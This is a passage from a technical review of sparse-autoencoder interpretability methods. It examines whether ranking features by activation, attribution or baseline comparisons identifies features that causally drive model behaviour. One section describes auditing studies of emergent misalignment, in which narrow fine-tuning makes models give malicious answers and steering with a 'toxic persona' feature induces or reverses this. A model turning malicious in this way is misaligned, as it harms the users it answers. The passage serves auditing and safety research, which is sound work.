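The size of the errors depends on what researchers are estimating. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to edges, the connections between a model's components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large as those effects, because the true curve started steeply and then levelled off. Effects seem to be easier to estimate for SAE features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes these estimates as generally quite good, though sometimes too low and less accurate in early layers, and reports that integrated gradients clearly improved them.

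Guo and colleagues tested how large an edit can be before the linear estimate of its effect becomes inaccurate. For small steering steps in four models, the estimate matched the measured change almost exactly. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured response differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. When they zeroed single features, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where anything changed. Attribution is therefore reasonably reliable for edits about as large as a feature's natural activations, but much less reliable for the very strong steering that many studies use.

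### The scale problem

If we multiply a feature's activation $a_i$ by a positive number $c$ and divide its decoder direction $d_i$ by $c$, its contribution $a_i d_i$ stays the same. Its sensitivity becomes $g_i / c$, so the product $a_i g_i$ doesn't change either, but the feature's rank by activation can change. Activations are therefore comparable across features only if all decoder directions have the same length.

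Features in published dictionaries sometimes have decoder vectors of different lengths. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured these lengths in two widely used sets of SAEs. In Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2, all 14 features they checked had a length of exactly 1. In Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1, the lengths of 40 features ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. The shortest belonged to a feature linked to the model's helpful-assistant persona and the longest to one linked to entrancement. At equal activation, the entrancement feature adds a vector about two and a half times as long as the persona feature does.

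The remedy is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction, as Templeton and colleagues did. *Llama Scope* (2024) uses that product during training to select the top $k$ features. An auditor still has to check whether a given tool displays the activation before or after the multiplication.

Even when feature vectors have equal lengths, their effects depend on direction as well as activation strength. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of many models, a single dominant direction carries 70–99.9% of the variance in activity. SAEs often rebuild this direction from dozens of features that each point only partly along it. A feature whose unit-length direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the dominant one needs an activation of 5 to contribute 1 unit along it. The rest of its contribution is perpendicular to the dominant direction, and the perpendicular parts of different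 features can cancel one another.

Such features can be highly active because they are inefficient. Removing one may also do considerable damage. In four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage and removed only the part of each feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, which is consistent with ablation disrupting the cancellation. A feature can therefore have both a high activation and a large ablation effect without representing anything in particular about the text.

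### When activation ranking would work

Suppose every decoder direction has length 1 and every baseline is zero. The attribution formula then shows what activation ranking needs in order to succeed. The calculation that follows comes from no published paper and is a simplified model. Taking logarithms of the size of the effect turns the product into a sum:

$$\log|E_i| \approx \log a_i + \log|g_i|$$

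Let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviations of the two terms on the right across the active features, and suppose the terms are independent. The covariance of $\log a_i$ with the sum is then $\sigma_a^2$, and the variance of the sum is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2$. The correlation between log activation and log effect is therefore

$$r = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_g^2}} = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_g^2}}$$

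If sensitivity varies three times as much as activation, $r = 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The same model predicts how many features would be in both the top ten by activation and the top ten by influence. The last column below gives this number, assuming 162 active features (a minimum for the Kobe Bryant prompt) and bell-shaped distributions for both logarithms.

| $\sigma_g$ relative to $\sigma_a$ | Correlation | Features shared by the two top tens |
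|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.95 | about 7.5 |
| Equal | 0.71 | about 4 |
| Three times | 0.32 | just under 2 |

Chance would give 0.6 shared features. The three that Templeton and colleagues found would correspond to sensitivity varying about one and a half times as much as activation, though a single hand-picked prompt isn't enough to establish that. Activation ranking works well when features differ much more in how strongly they fire than in how much the model responds to them. It should do best on similar features and worst on a mixture of punctuation, topic and decision features.

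Independence is the weak assumption. If the two logarithms have correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$r = \frac{\sigma_a + \rho\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_g}}$$

When sensitivity varies three times as much as activation, a correlation of −1/3 between them is enough to make $r$ zero. With a more negative correlation, the ranking would tend to put features with smaller effects first. Saturation could produce such a correlation, since strongly active features can push the output onto the flat part of the curve, where sensitivity is low and attribution, as shown above, understates their effect.

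The closest published measurement is of how often features fire, not how strongly. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared firing frequency with causal status in 20 SAEs. In three types of SAE, features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. In TopK SAEs the correlation was +0.74. The paper explains this exception by the TopK rule, which ties how often a feature fires to its average activation, which in turn affects attribution scores. Some of the positive correlation may therefore come from using attribution to measure causal status.

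Sensitivity also depends on the rest of the activity vector, so it isn't constant for each feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reviews earlier work in which the same steering edit had different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

Activation is probably a better guide to how much a feature changes the output as a whole. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures that change by the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an edit. For a small edit it is

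$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_i^2\; d_i^{\top} G\, d_i$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how strongly each direction affects the probabilities. Picozzi tested the general form of this formula with small edits to 11 models, and the measured change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction. A direction that leaves one answer's score alone will usually move some others, so total sensitivity probably varies less between features than sensitivity to a particular behaviour. If so, auditors face the harder case for an activation ranking, because they want to explain a particular behaviour.

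### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the features that fire strongly are different from those that influence the model's behaviour. They scored features separately for firing and influence, using 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and 9B (4,200 features).

Both scores use $\ell$, a feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens. For the input score, the researchers took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and collected the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is that collection,

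$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A high score means that the feature fires on the same tokens its direction would promote. A score of zero means only that the two sets of tokens differ, and the feature may still respond to its input.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then found $\ell^*$, the token in $\ell$ that the model ranked highest. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

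$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it produced nothing related to the word. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from the word "primary". The "hair" feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

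Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those few had odd effects. One, whose top logit-lens token is "contact", made the model write "lenses" over and over, a word that often follows "contact".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score identifies features useful for steering. They generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many of the feature's logit-lens tokens appeared in each. The average was 0.5–0.6 without selection and 1.1–1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not raise the average. Depth explains part of the gain, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 before any selection. Some of the gain is also expected because the output score and the test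 result both rise when a feature promotes its own logit-lens tokens.

A more independent test steered a chat version of Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods on which SAEs had done poorly. A judge model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

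| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement compares the selected features with AxBench's original figures. Compared with the researchers' own rerun, selection improved the score less, by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement came from differences between the two runs, possibly in the sampled instructions or the judge. Prompting the model still worked about twice as well as using the selected features.

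The scores explain how an auditor's list of early-layer features can be full of strong, well-labelled ones that have little steering effect. But the output score tests only whether a feature promotes its own tokens, on one neutral prompt and at an unnatural strength, so these features may still influence the model in other ways.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) traces the gap between activation and effect to the SAE's weights. A feature's activation depends on its encoder vector, which reads the model's activity, and its sensitivity depends on its decoder vector, which writes to that activity. Training doesn't force the two vectors to match. Their cosine similarity averages about 0.8 in Gemma Scope, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and is much lower throughout Llama Scope. A feature can therefore respond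 strongly to a text but write something that later layers hardly use.

Liu and Deng identify the tokens a feature reads by multiplying its encoder vector by the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, and the tokens it writes by applying the logit lens to its decoder vector. They count a feature as semantic on either side if its top tokens there form a coherent group, such as variants of one word. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, the share of semantic features on both sides is high in early and late layers and lower in the middle. In Llama 3.1, which has separate matrices, the share on the reading side is high in early layers and almost zero after the first third of the model, while the share on the writing side rises from near zero to over 50% at the last layer. The input score of Arad and colleagues relies on the logit lens, so it would probably miss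 Llama's early token detectors.

An ablation experiment tested the features' effect on the output. In each of 16 layers across the two models, up to 100 semantic features were sampled. Each was zeroed where it fires most strongly, and the change in the score of its top token was measured. Each semantic feature was compared with a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly equal length. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02–0.13 for the comparison features.

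However, sensitivity alone does not explain the whole gap, because the test matched pairs on decoder length but not on activation. Each semantic feature was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active. The test also measured the change in the semantic feature's own token, although the change across the whole vocabulary was also much larger for semantic features.

Features without a coherent group of output tokens can act through attention instead. Liu and Deng calculated how each decoder vector would change which earlier tokens a position attends to in the next layer. They selected features whose vectors would focus that attention on a few tokens. Zeroing one of these features changed the attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much, depending on the layer, as zeroing a comparison feature with a decoder vector of similar length. The same reservation about activation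 applies here. In both Gemma models, the features that interact most with attention are mostly non-semantic, so an auditor who discarded every feature without a clear effect on output tokens would lose many of them.

### Where a feature peaks and what made it fire

Because of attention, a feature can also fire in a different place from the evidence that activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, using CLIP, a model that processes an image as a grid of patches. One feature, which they call "Despair", peaks on a patch of bare floor, but they traced its activation back to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

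One test of such traces started from a blank image and added patches of the original in order of importance. Adding the patches that the trace ranked highest restored the feature's activation much better than adding the patches where the feature had been most active. This mismatch becomes more common with depth. A manual inspection of the first 100 features in each layer found that features whose activation peaked away from the patches that caused it were scarce before layer 9 and made up about 14% at layer 22.

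Language models also use attention to move information between positions, so the highlighted token may not be the text that triggered the feature. Han and colleagues leave testing for this pattern in language models to future work. If it holds there, it would affect labels more than rankings, because the feature would keep its rank but its label would describe the wrong words.

Knowing where in an image a feature fires may not show what the feature represents. Gu and colleagues found pairs of image features that fire on nearly the same regions but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. They made the difference visible by strengthening or weakening each feature and converting the edited activity back into an image. Adding these images to examples of high and low activation slightly improved a judge model's accuracy at predicting which of two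 new bird photographs would activate a feature more, from 73.0% to 74.8%. On the broader ImageNet collection, accuracy fell slightly for one of the two models tested.

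## How closely do activation rankings match causal tests?

Only experiments can show how often a feature's activation and its effect differ. The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI. Researchers there ranked features by activation difference to explain why some models had turned malicious, and later tested that kind of ranking against one based on attribution.

### The search for persona features

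Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for its causes in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer.

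"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used two steps to find features that cause misalignment. It first ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended prompts before and after training that made the model misaligned, ranked features by how much their mean activation rose, averaged across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. It then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at one fixed strength and picked out those that caused the most misalignment. For these, it adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features remained. Adding them made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

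In Wang and colleagues' ranking of 2.1 million features, the one with the most control over misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is tenth. The ranking worked very well here, since an auditor who read only the first ten features would have found it. Its precision is still unknown, because the researchers kept only the ten features with the strongest effects, not every feature that had an effect.

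Results were more mixed at the other end of the ranking. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applied the same procedure to the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most, adding each one back to the misaligned models. The feature with the largest fall was also the most effective, bringing misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. In chats, it fires most strongly where the assistant's reply begins. The other nine of the ten most effective features ranked 66th, 75th, 135th, 249th, 278th, 348th, 505th, 860th and 950th.

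| Length of the list | Most effective ten included | Expected if the 1,000 were in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 |
| 500 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Apart from the first place, the order within the top 1,000 features was only a little better than random. A random order would put three or more of the ten effective features in the top 100 about 7% of the time. The count in the last row had to be 10 because the researchers tested only the top 1,000 features. Two of the ten ranked below 850th, so there is no reason to think that effective features stop at the 1,000th place.

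Many of these features passed only one of the two steering tests. Adding them to a misaligned model restored good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI describes them as protective, whereas steering with the persona features could both cause and reverse misalignment.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the work in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a shorter list of features. It ranked 131,072 features by how closely each decoder direction matched the change in the model's average activity, and kept the top 200. The researchers then chose ten per model using labels, steering results and their own judgement. Zeroing those ten at a single layer clearly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. Because steering results helped select the ten, this supports the whole procedure,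 not the ranking alone.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) still takes the 200 features whose activation rises most in each training domain as its candidates for causal involvement, then narrows them down by their labels. A cutoff of 200 would have missed six of the ten protective features in OpenAI's search. The two studies use different models and dictionaries, so the loss could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

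### Activation difference against attribution difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing changed the first step of this search to rank features by attribution instead of activation difference. They argue that the features with the largest activation differences don't necessarily cause the behaviour, so ranking by difference may miss the most important features.

Two case studies compared ranking features by attribution with ranking them by activation. The first used a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information. The researchers took prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to good ones, and collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one aligned. The second used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, with 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate replies. In each case, the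 researchers listed the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the paired completions and, for comparison, the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

The researchers tested each listed feature by steering. They subtracted it from the misaligned model and added it to the aligned model, then sampled new completions and had GPT-5 grade them. They also steered with random features to find the range of scores that an arbitrary direction produces.

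In both case studies, and in both directions of steering, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour than the activation-difference list did, and the average change was larger. The researchers plot these results without stating counts, so the experiment shows which list was better but not what fraction of the features in either list changed the behaviour. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, where a model learns many behaviours at once and more features shift for unrelated reasons.

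Attribution estimates the effect of removing a feature at its natural activation, while steering tests whether changing the feature can control the model's behaviour, so the result is not circular. The experiment provides weaker evidence about which features the model used when it wrote the original bad answers.

A harder problem is that the two lists differ in more than the use of gradients. The method scores tokens of the prompt, and both completions in a pair, $C$ and $C'$, follow the same prompt. The activity $x_t$ on those tokens is therefore identical for both. Subtracting one attribution from the other leaves

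$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = \big(d_i \cdot (\nabla_{x_t} L_{C'} - \nabla_{x_t} L_{C})\big)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The whole contrast comes from the gradients. An activation-difference ranking on the same tokens would score every feature zero, so the activation ranking had to compare two models instead. The experiment therefore compares two complete procedures, and can't separate the benefit of including sensitivity from the benefit of comparing good and bad completions from a single model. Ranking features by their activation on the completions themselves would help separate these benefits, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report such a ranking.

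One feature, which the researchers call "provocative", came first on the attribution list in both case studies. It was also the strongest steering feature on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. It activates most strongly on political arguments and heated public commentary, and its top logit-lens tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". An auditor who saw only a label such as "political argumentation" would have had little reason to connect the feature with bad health advice, wherever it ranked.

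### What a two-step search cannot recover

Dupre la Tour and Mossing still use two steps, because steering and grading are too expensive to run on 2 million features. Any such search has a limit on recall that the second step cannot raise. Let $K$ be the features that the first step keeps, $C$ the features that contribute to the behaviour, and $F$ the members of $C$ that the second step confirms. Since $F$ can only contain features from $K$,

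$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F|}{|C|} \le \frac{|K \cap C|}{|C|}$$

In an invented example, a dictionary has 2 million features, and 40 of them contribute to a behaviour. An activation-difference ranking keeps 1,000 features, including 12 of the 40. Steering then correctly confirms those 12 and rejects the other 988. Precision is 100%, but recall is 30%, and better steering couldn't raise it because the ranking had already dropped the other 28 features. The auditor would get the same result if the behaviour had only 12 causes.

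Checking a random sample of the discarded features wouldn't help much. In this example, 28 causal features are mixed in with 1,999,000 others, so an auditor testing discarded features at random would need roughly 70,000 tests, on average, to find the first one.

A second ranking would be more useful. Suppose the first ranking led to 12 confirmed features and the second leads to 20, with 6 in common. If the two rankings miss features independently, the first found about 30% of all the features (6 of 20), so the total is about 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals in a first catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second. Rankings by activation and attribution are probably not independent, since attribution includes activation. They would tend to find and miss the same features, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total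 too small.

The OpenAI researchers ran into the same limit. Their original search kept only features whose activation rose, but the feature that restored good behaviour most effectively ranked last because its activation had fallen the most. Steering the 1,000 rising features more carefully could not have revealed it, so the researchers had to change how they selected features in the first place.

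The second step could also have dropped features that needed a different steering strength. Wang and colleagues first steered all 1,000 candidates at one strength, then adjusted the strength only for those that had done well.

### Causal features in a growing dictionary

Larger dictionaries make the first step more important. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka compared SAEs of seven sizes, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000, and as causal if its average attribution score on 200 ordinary texts exceeded a fixed threshold.

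| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Firing features | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Causal features | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

On these counts, causal features fell from 2.1% of firing features in the smallest dictionary to 0.6% in the larger one. A ranking would therefore have to beat random selection by a wider margin to reach the same precision. Only the change between dictionaries is informative, because the researchers set the threshold so that 2% of the smallest dictionary would pass.

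The growth also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the causal count grew 21-fold, faster than the number of firing features. At three-tenths it grew 12-fold, and at higher thresholds between 3-fold and 4.4-fold. Sarkar and Deka had set a test in advance that required growth below 10-fold at four of five thresholds. Growth stayed below that limit at only three, and they report the test as failed. A second sweep in their appendix gives growth of 4.0-fold to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth at three-tenths.

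They also had to choose SAEs with about the same number of active features per token. In another series without this restriction, the causal count rose from 328 to 28,801. The widening gap therefore applies to features with large attribution scores in SAEs of similar sparsity, and may not hold more generally.

The same study supplied the correlations, described earlier, between how often a feature fires and whether it is causal. In three of the four types of SAE they were negative, even though the causal score has a built-in link to firing frequency. The score is an average of $|a_i g_i|$, which is zero whenever the feature is off. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ fires,

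$$\text{score}_i = p_i \times \mathbb{E}\big[\,|a_i g_i| \;\big|\; a_i > 0\,\big]$$

Other things being equal, a feature that fires ten times as often gets ten times the score. The negative correlation in those three types of SAE suggests that their rare features have much larger effects when they fire.

These results don't directly test a ranking by strength, and Sarkar and Deka don't report how strength relates to causal status. Suppose one feature is active on 40% of tokens with an activation of 1, and another on 0.1% of tokens with an activation of 60. On a passage where both fire, the rare feature ranks far higher by activation. If rare features usually fire strongly, the negative correlations would even support activation rankings.

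How well their attribution scores identify causal features depends on the test. When they compared the scores with exact interventions, the rank correlation was 0.84 for activation patching, which copies in values from another run of the model, and above 0.95 among the top 5% of scores. The overall correlation was only 0.36 for zero ablation and 0.19 for mean ablation, where the interval included zero. The three-out-of-ten result on the Kobe Bryant prompt came from ablation, which the scores matched poorly.

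Which features rank highly can depend heavily on the text used. Sarkar and Deka took the 56 grammar features that *Sparse Feature Circuits* had identified in one layer of Pythia-70M and looked for them in their own attribution ranking. On sentences that used the grammar rule, the top 5% of features (1,639 of them) included 55 of the 56, so recall was 98% but precision was about 3%. On ordinary text, recall dropped to 4%.

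### Three hundred features with almost no effect

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report a null result from ablating 300 features one at a time. They studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They selected the features by activation and by correlation with the errors in the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. (They describe the activation filter as frequency in one place and magnitude in another.)

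The average change in calibration error was 0.0125 percentage points, and the middle half of the changes fell between −0.005 and +0.028 points. But a small network that Miao and colleagues trained on the full activity vector cut Mistral-7B's calibration error on a broad knowledge test from 18.5% to 3.3%. The model's activity therefore contained useful information about correctness, but none of the 300 features had much influence on calibration by itself.

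Miao and colleagues didn't compare these features with unselected ones, so we can't know whether the selection beat chance. The order of the list doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because calibration and accuracy didn't improve when they ranked the features by measured ablation effects and steered with the top 50 to 300. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and calibration error rose by 0.14. They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many directions.

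Because the measure is an average over all questions, it may also have hidden effects that occur on only a few of them. If a feature is active on one question in a hundred and shifts the model's confidence by 5 points there, removing it changes average confidence by only 0.05 points. The 5-point shift would still matter to an auditor investigating one of those questions.

### Evidence that strong features matter

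*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for using activation to find the features that drive behaviour. The researchers trained an SAE with 384 features on a planner that chooses a car's path from one front camera. They edited images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and kept the car's recent motion and intended route the same. For the features that responded most, they compared how much the edit changed the feature's activation with how much amplifying the feature changed the car's braking.

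Activation response and steering effect had the same sign 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.17, so activation response accounted for about 3% of the variation in steering effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relationship as consistently positive, and it was positive for all three edits, but it was too weak for an auditor to rely on when picking individual features.

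A broader test used 270 features and no image edits. For each feature, it compared the natural correlation with an aspect of the planned path to the effect of amplifying the feature.

| Aspect of the plan | Same sign | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 | 0.349 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 | 0.368 |
| Margin between the best two paths | 58.1% | 0.233 | 0.283 |
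| Spread of proposed paths | 61.5% | 0.231 | 0.352 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 | −0.025 |

Sideways displacement has a correlation of 0.686, but its rank correlation is only half as large, so a few features with extreme values probably account for much of the higher figure. Curvature is the most important exception. Its signs agreed less often than chance, by the same margin that the signs for sideways displacement agreed more often. The researchers attribute this to curvature's numerical instability. Without the steering results, though, no one could have told from the natural correlations that curvature was the unreliable measure.

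Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, come closest to testing activation strength itself. Using several kinds of dictionary on eight language models, they zeroed the one, two, four or eight most active features at one layer at a time and measured how much further the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original. This additional shift averaged 0.086 for standard SAEs, 0.107 for TopK SAEs, 0.185 for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 0.216 for the researchers' own method. Their method trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's and ties the last layer to the output.

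These scores alone don't show that the most active features matter more than others, since removing strong features also removes more of the model's activity. Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran a control on GPT-2 Large, removing other active features matched for activation magnitude. The most active features scored 0.229 and the matched ones 0.151 with their own method, and 0.191 and 0.139 with the output-preserving SAE. Both ablations changed the activity vector by a similar proportion, so size alone doesn't explain the top features' larger effect.

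The matched features still produced about two-thirds to three-quarters as much change, which suggests that most of the effect came from the amount of activity removed. The control also covered only dictionaries trained using the model's output, so it is unclear whether it would give the same result for the standard SAEs that most auditors use.

Rankings by activation difference can be useful for choosing groups of features, even when the exact order isn't useful. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined four ways of choosing features for steering, including differences in average activation and in firing frequency. They kept the top 50 features from a list of 100 and replaced the other 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original 100. The order was therefore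 not optimal, but this isn't strong evidence against the ranking, because some draws would likely win by luck if features at those ranks were about equally good.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to concepts that training has split across several features. One of these features may rank high while a near-duplicate with a similar decoder direction ranks low. When they added such neighbours to the lists, steering success improved in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. The typical gain was a little over one point, so omitting these features made fairly little difference when steering with a large group.

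### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from what each test measures. Kaneko and colleagues recorded any change in the next-token probabilities, and a strongly active feature adds a long vector, which is likely to change some of them. Miao and colleagues measured only calibration, averaged over many questions, and a long vector can change the model's choice of words without affecting calibration. The OpenAI studies also tested a particular behaviour, and there the model's sensitivity to each feature made a visible difference.

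The number of features in each edit also matters, because removing ten features together leaves fewer substitutes than removing one. This fits the success of the ten-feature ablations in Llama and Qwen. But it can't fully explain the calibration result, because steering with hundreds of features also failed there.

Distance from the output may also affect how closely activation rankings match causal tests. In the driving study, the features came from the last block before the planner proposed its paths, so their effect was unlikely to be lost in later computation. OpenAI's features came from the middle of a large language model. But agreement in the driving study was weak, so being close to the output is not enough to make the two match closely.

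The clearest evidence is about how the dictionary was trained, because Kaneko and colleagues compared several kinds of dictionary on the same models. Removing the most active features changed the output more than twice as much in dictionaries trained by their method as in standard SAEs. The OpenAI dictionary and most public ones are standard SAEs, which are trained without regard to how later layers use the model's activations.

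## Does comparing activations with a baseline fix the ranking?

A plain activation ranking can't distinguish a feature that fires strongly on one text from one that fires strongly on almost every text. Comparing each activation with a baseline can, and it takes little effort because it needs more text but no edits to the model. OpenAI's activation-difference lists used this kind of comparison. A good baseline makes a list much more specific to the text or behaviour in question, but it doesn't show how the model responds to the listed features.

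### Why common features take the top places

Although SAEs are sparse, some of their features fire on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these features came from a flaw in training, they removed the part of the model's activity that the features cover and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no features that fire so often, so these frequent features reflect something in the model.

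Many of them track facts that are relevant to almost any text. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which helps the model predict where a full stop should go. Others track the part of speech or the current topic, and some near the output promote words that begin with a particular letter. These features are active in nearly every transcript, so they are candidates for the top places on every list.

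*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives an example from a model that turns passages into vectors for a search engine. For a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s, ranking by activation alone put common features such as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" at the top. After the researchers weighted features by rarity, "Historical financial and social benchmarks circa 1960" came first.

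### Three corrections

The simplest correction is to subtract a contrast set. If $\bar{a}_i^{A}$ is feature $i$'s mean activation on text that shows the behaviour and $\bar{a}_i^{B}$ its mean on text that doesn't, the score is

$$\text{difference}_i = \bar{a}_i^{A} - \bar{a}_i^{B}$$

Comparing activations with a baseline cancels whatever the two sets of text have in common. A syntax feature should drop out of the ranking, but a topic feature will stay near the top if its topic is missing from the baseline.

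A second option is to divide the difference by $\sigma_i$, the feature's standard deviation within the two sets. Statisticians call the result Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{A} - \bar{a}_i^{B}}{\sigma_i}$$

Dividing the difference in a feature's activation between the sets by its variation within them favours features that differ consistently between the sets over features that vary a lot within each one. It also removes the scale problem described earlier, since multiplying a feature's activations by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. However, a feature can rank first while adding only a tiny vector to the model's activity.

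*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses a weaker kind of standardisation. It rescales the differences by their spread across all features, which gives the method's two contrasts equal weight in the average but can't change the order of features within either one. The feature with the largest raw difference on the first contrast came only 15th overall because of the second contrast.

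The third correction weights a feature by its rarity. Search engines have long used the same idea to stop words like "the" from dominating results. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used the form

$$\text{score}_i = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_i(t)\right)\ln\frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $S$ is a set of chosen tokens in the transcript and $p_i$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature fires. A feature with a mean activation of 20 that fires on half of all tokens scores $20 \ln 2 = 13.9$. A feature with a mean activation of 4 that fires on one token in a thousand scores $4 \ln 1000 = 27.6$, so it moves ahead despite firing at a fifth of the strength. The weight changes slowly among rare features. It is 4.6 for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens and 6.9 for one that fires on 0.1%, so its main effect is to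 push very common features down.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of formula:

| | Syntax feature | Topic feature | Phrase feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on the text | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean activation on the contrast set | 19 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of all tokens on which it fires | 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| **Difference** | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
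| **Cohen's $d$** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| **Rarity-weighted score** | 13.9 | 41.4 | 27.6 |

The syntax feature ranks first by plain activation, the topic feature by difference or rarity, and the phrase feature by Cohen's $d$. The table doesn't show which of them affects the model's output.

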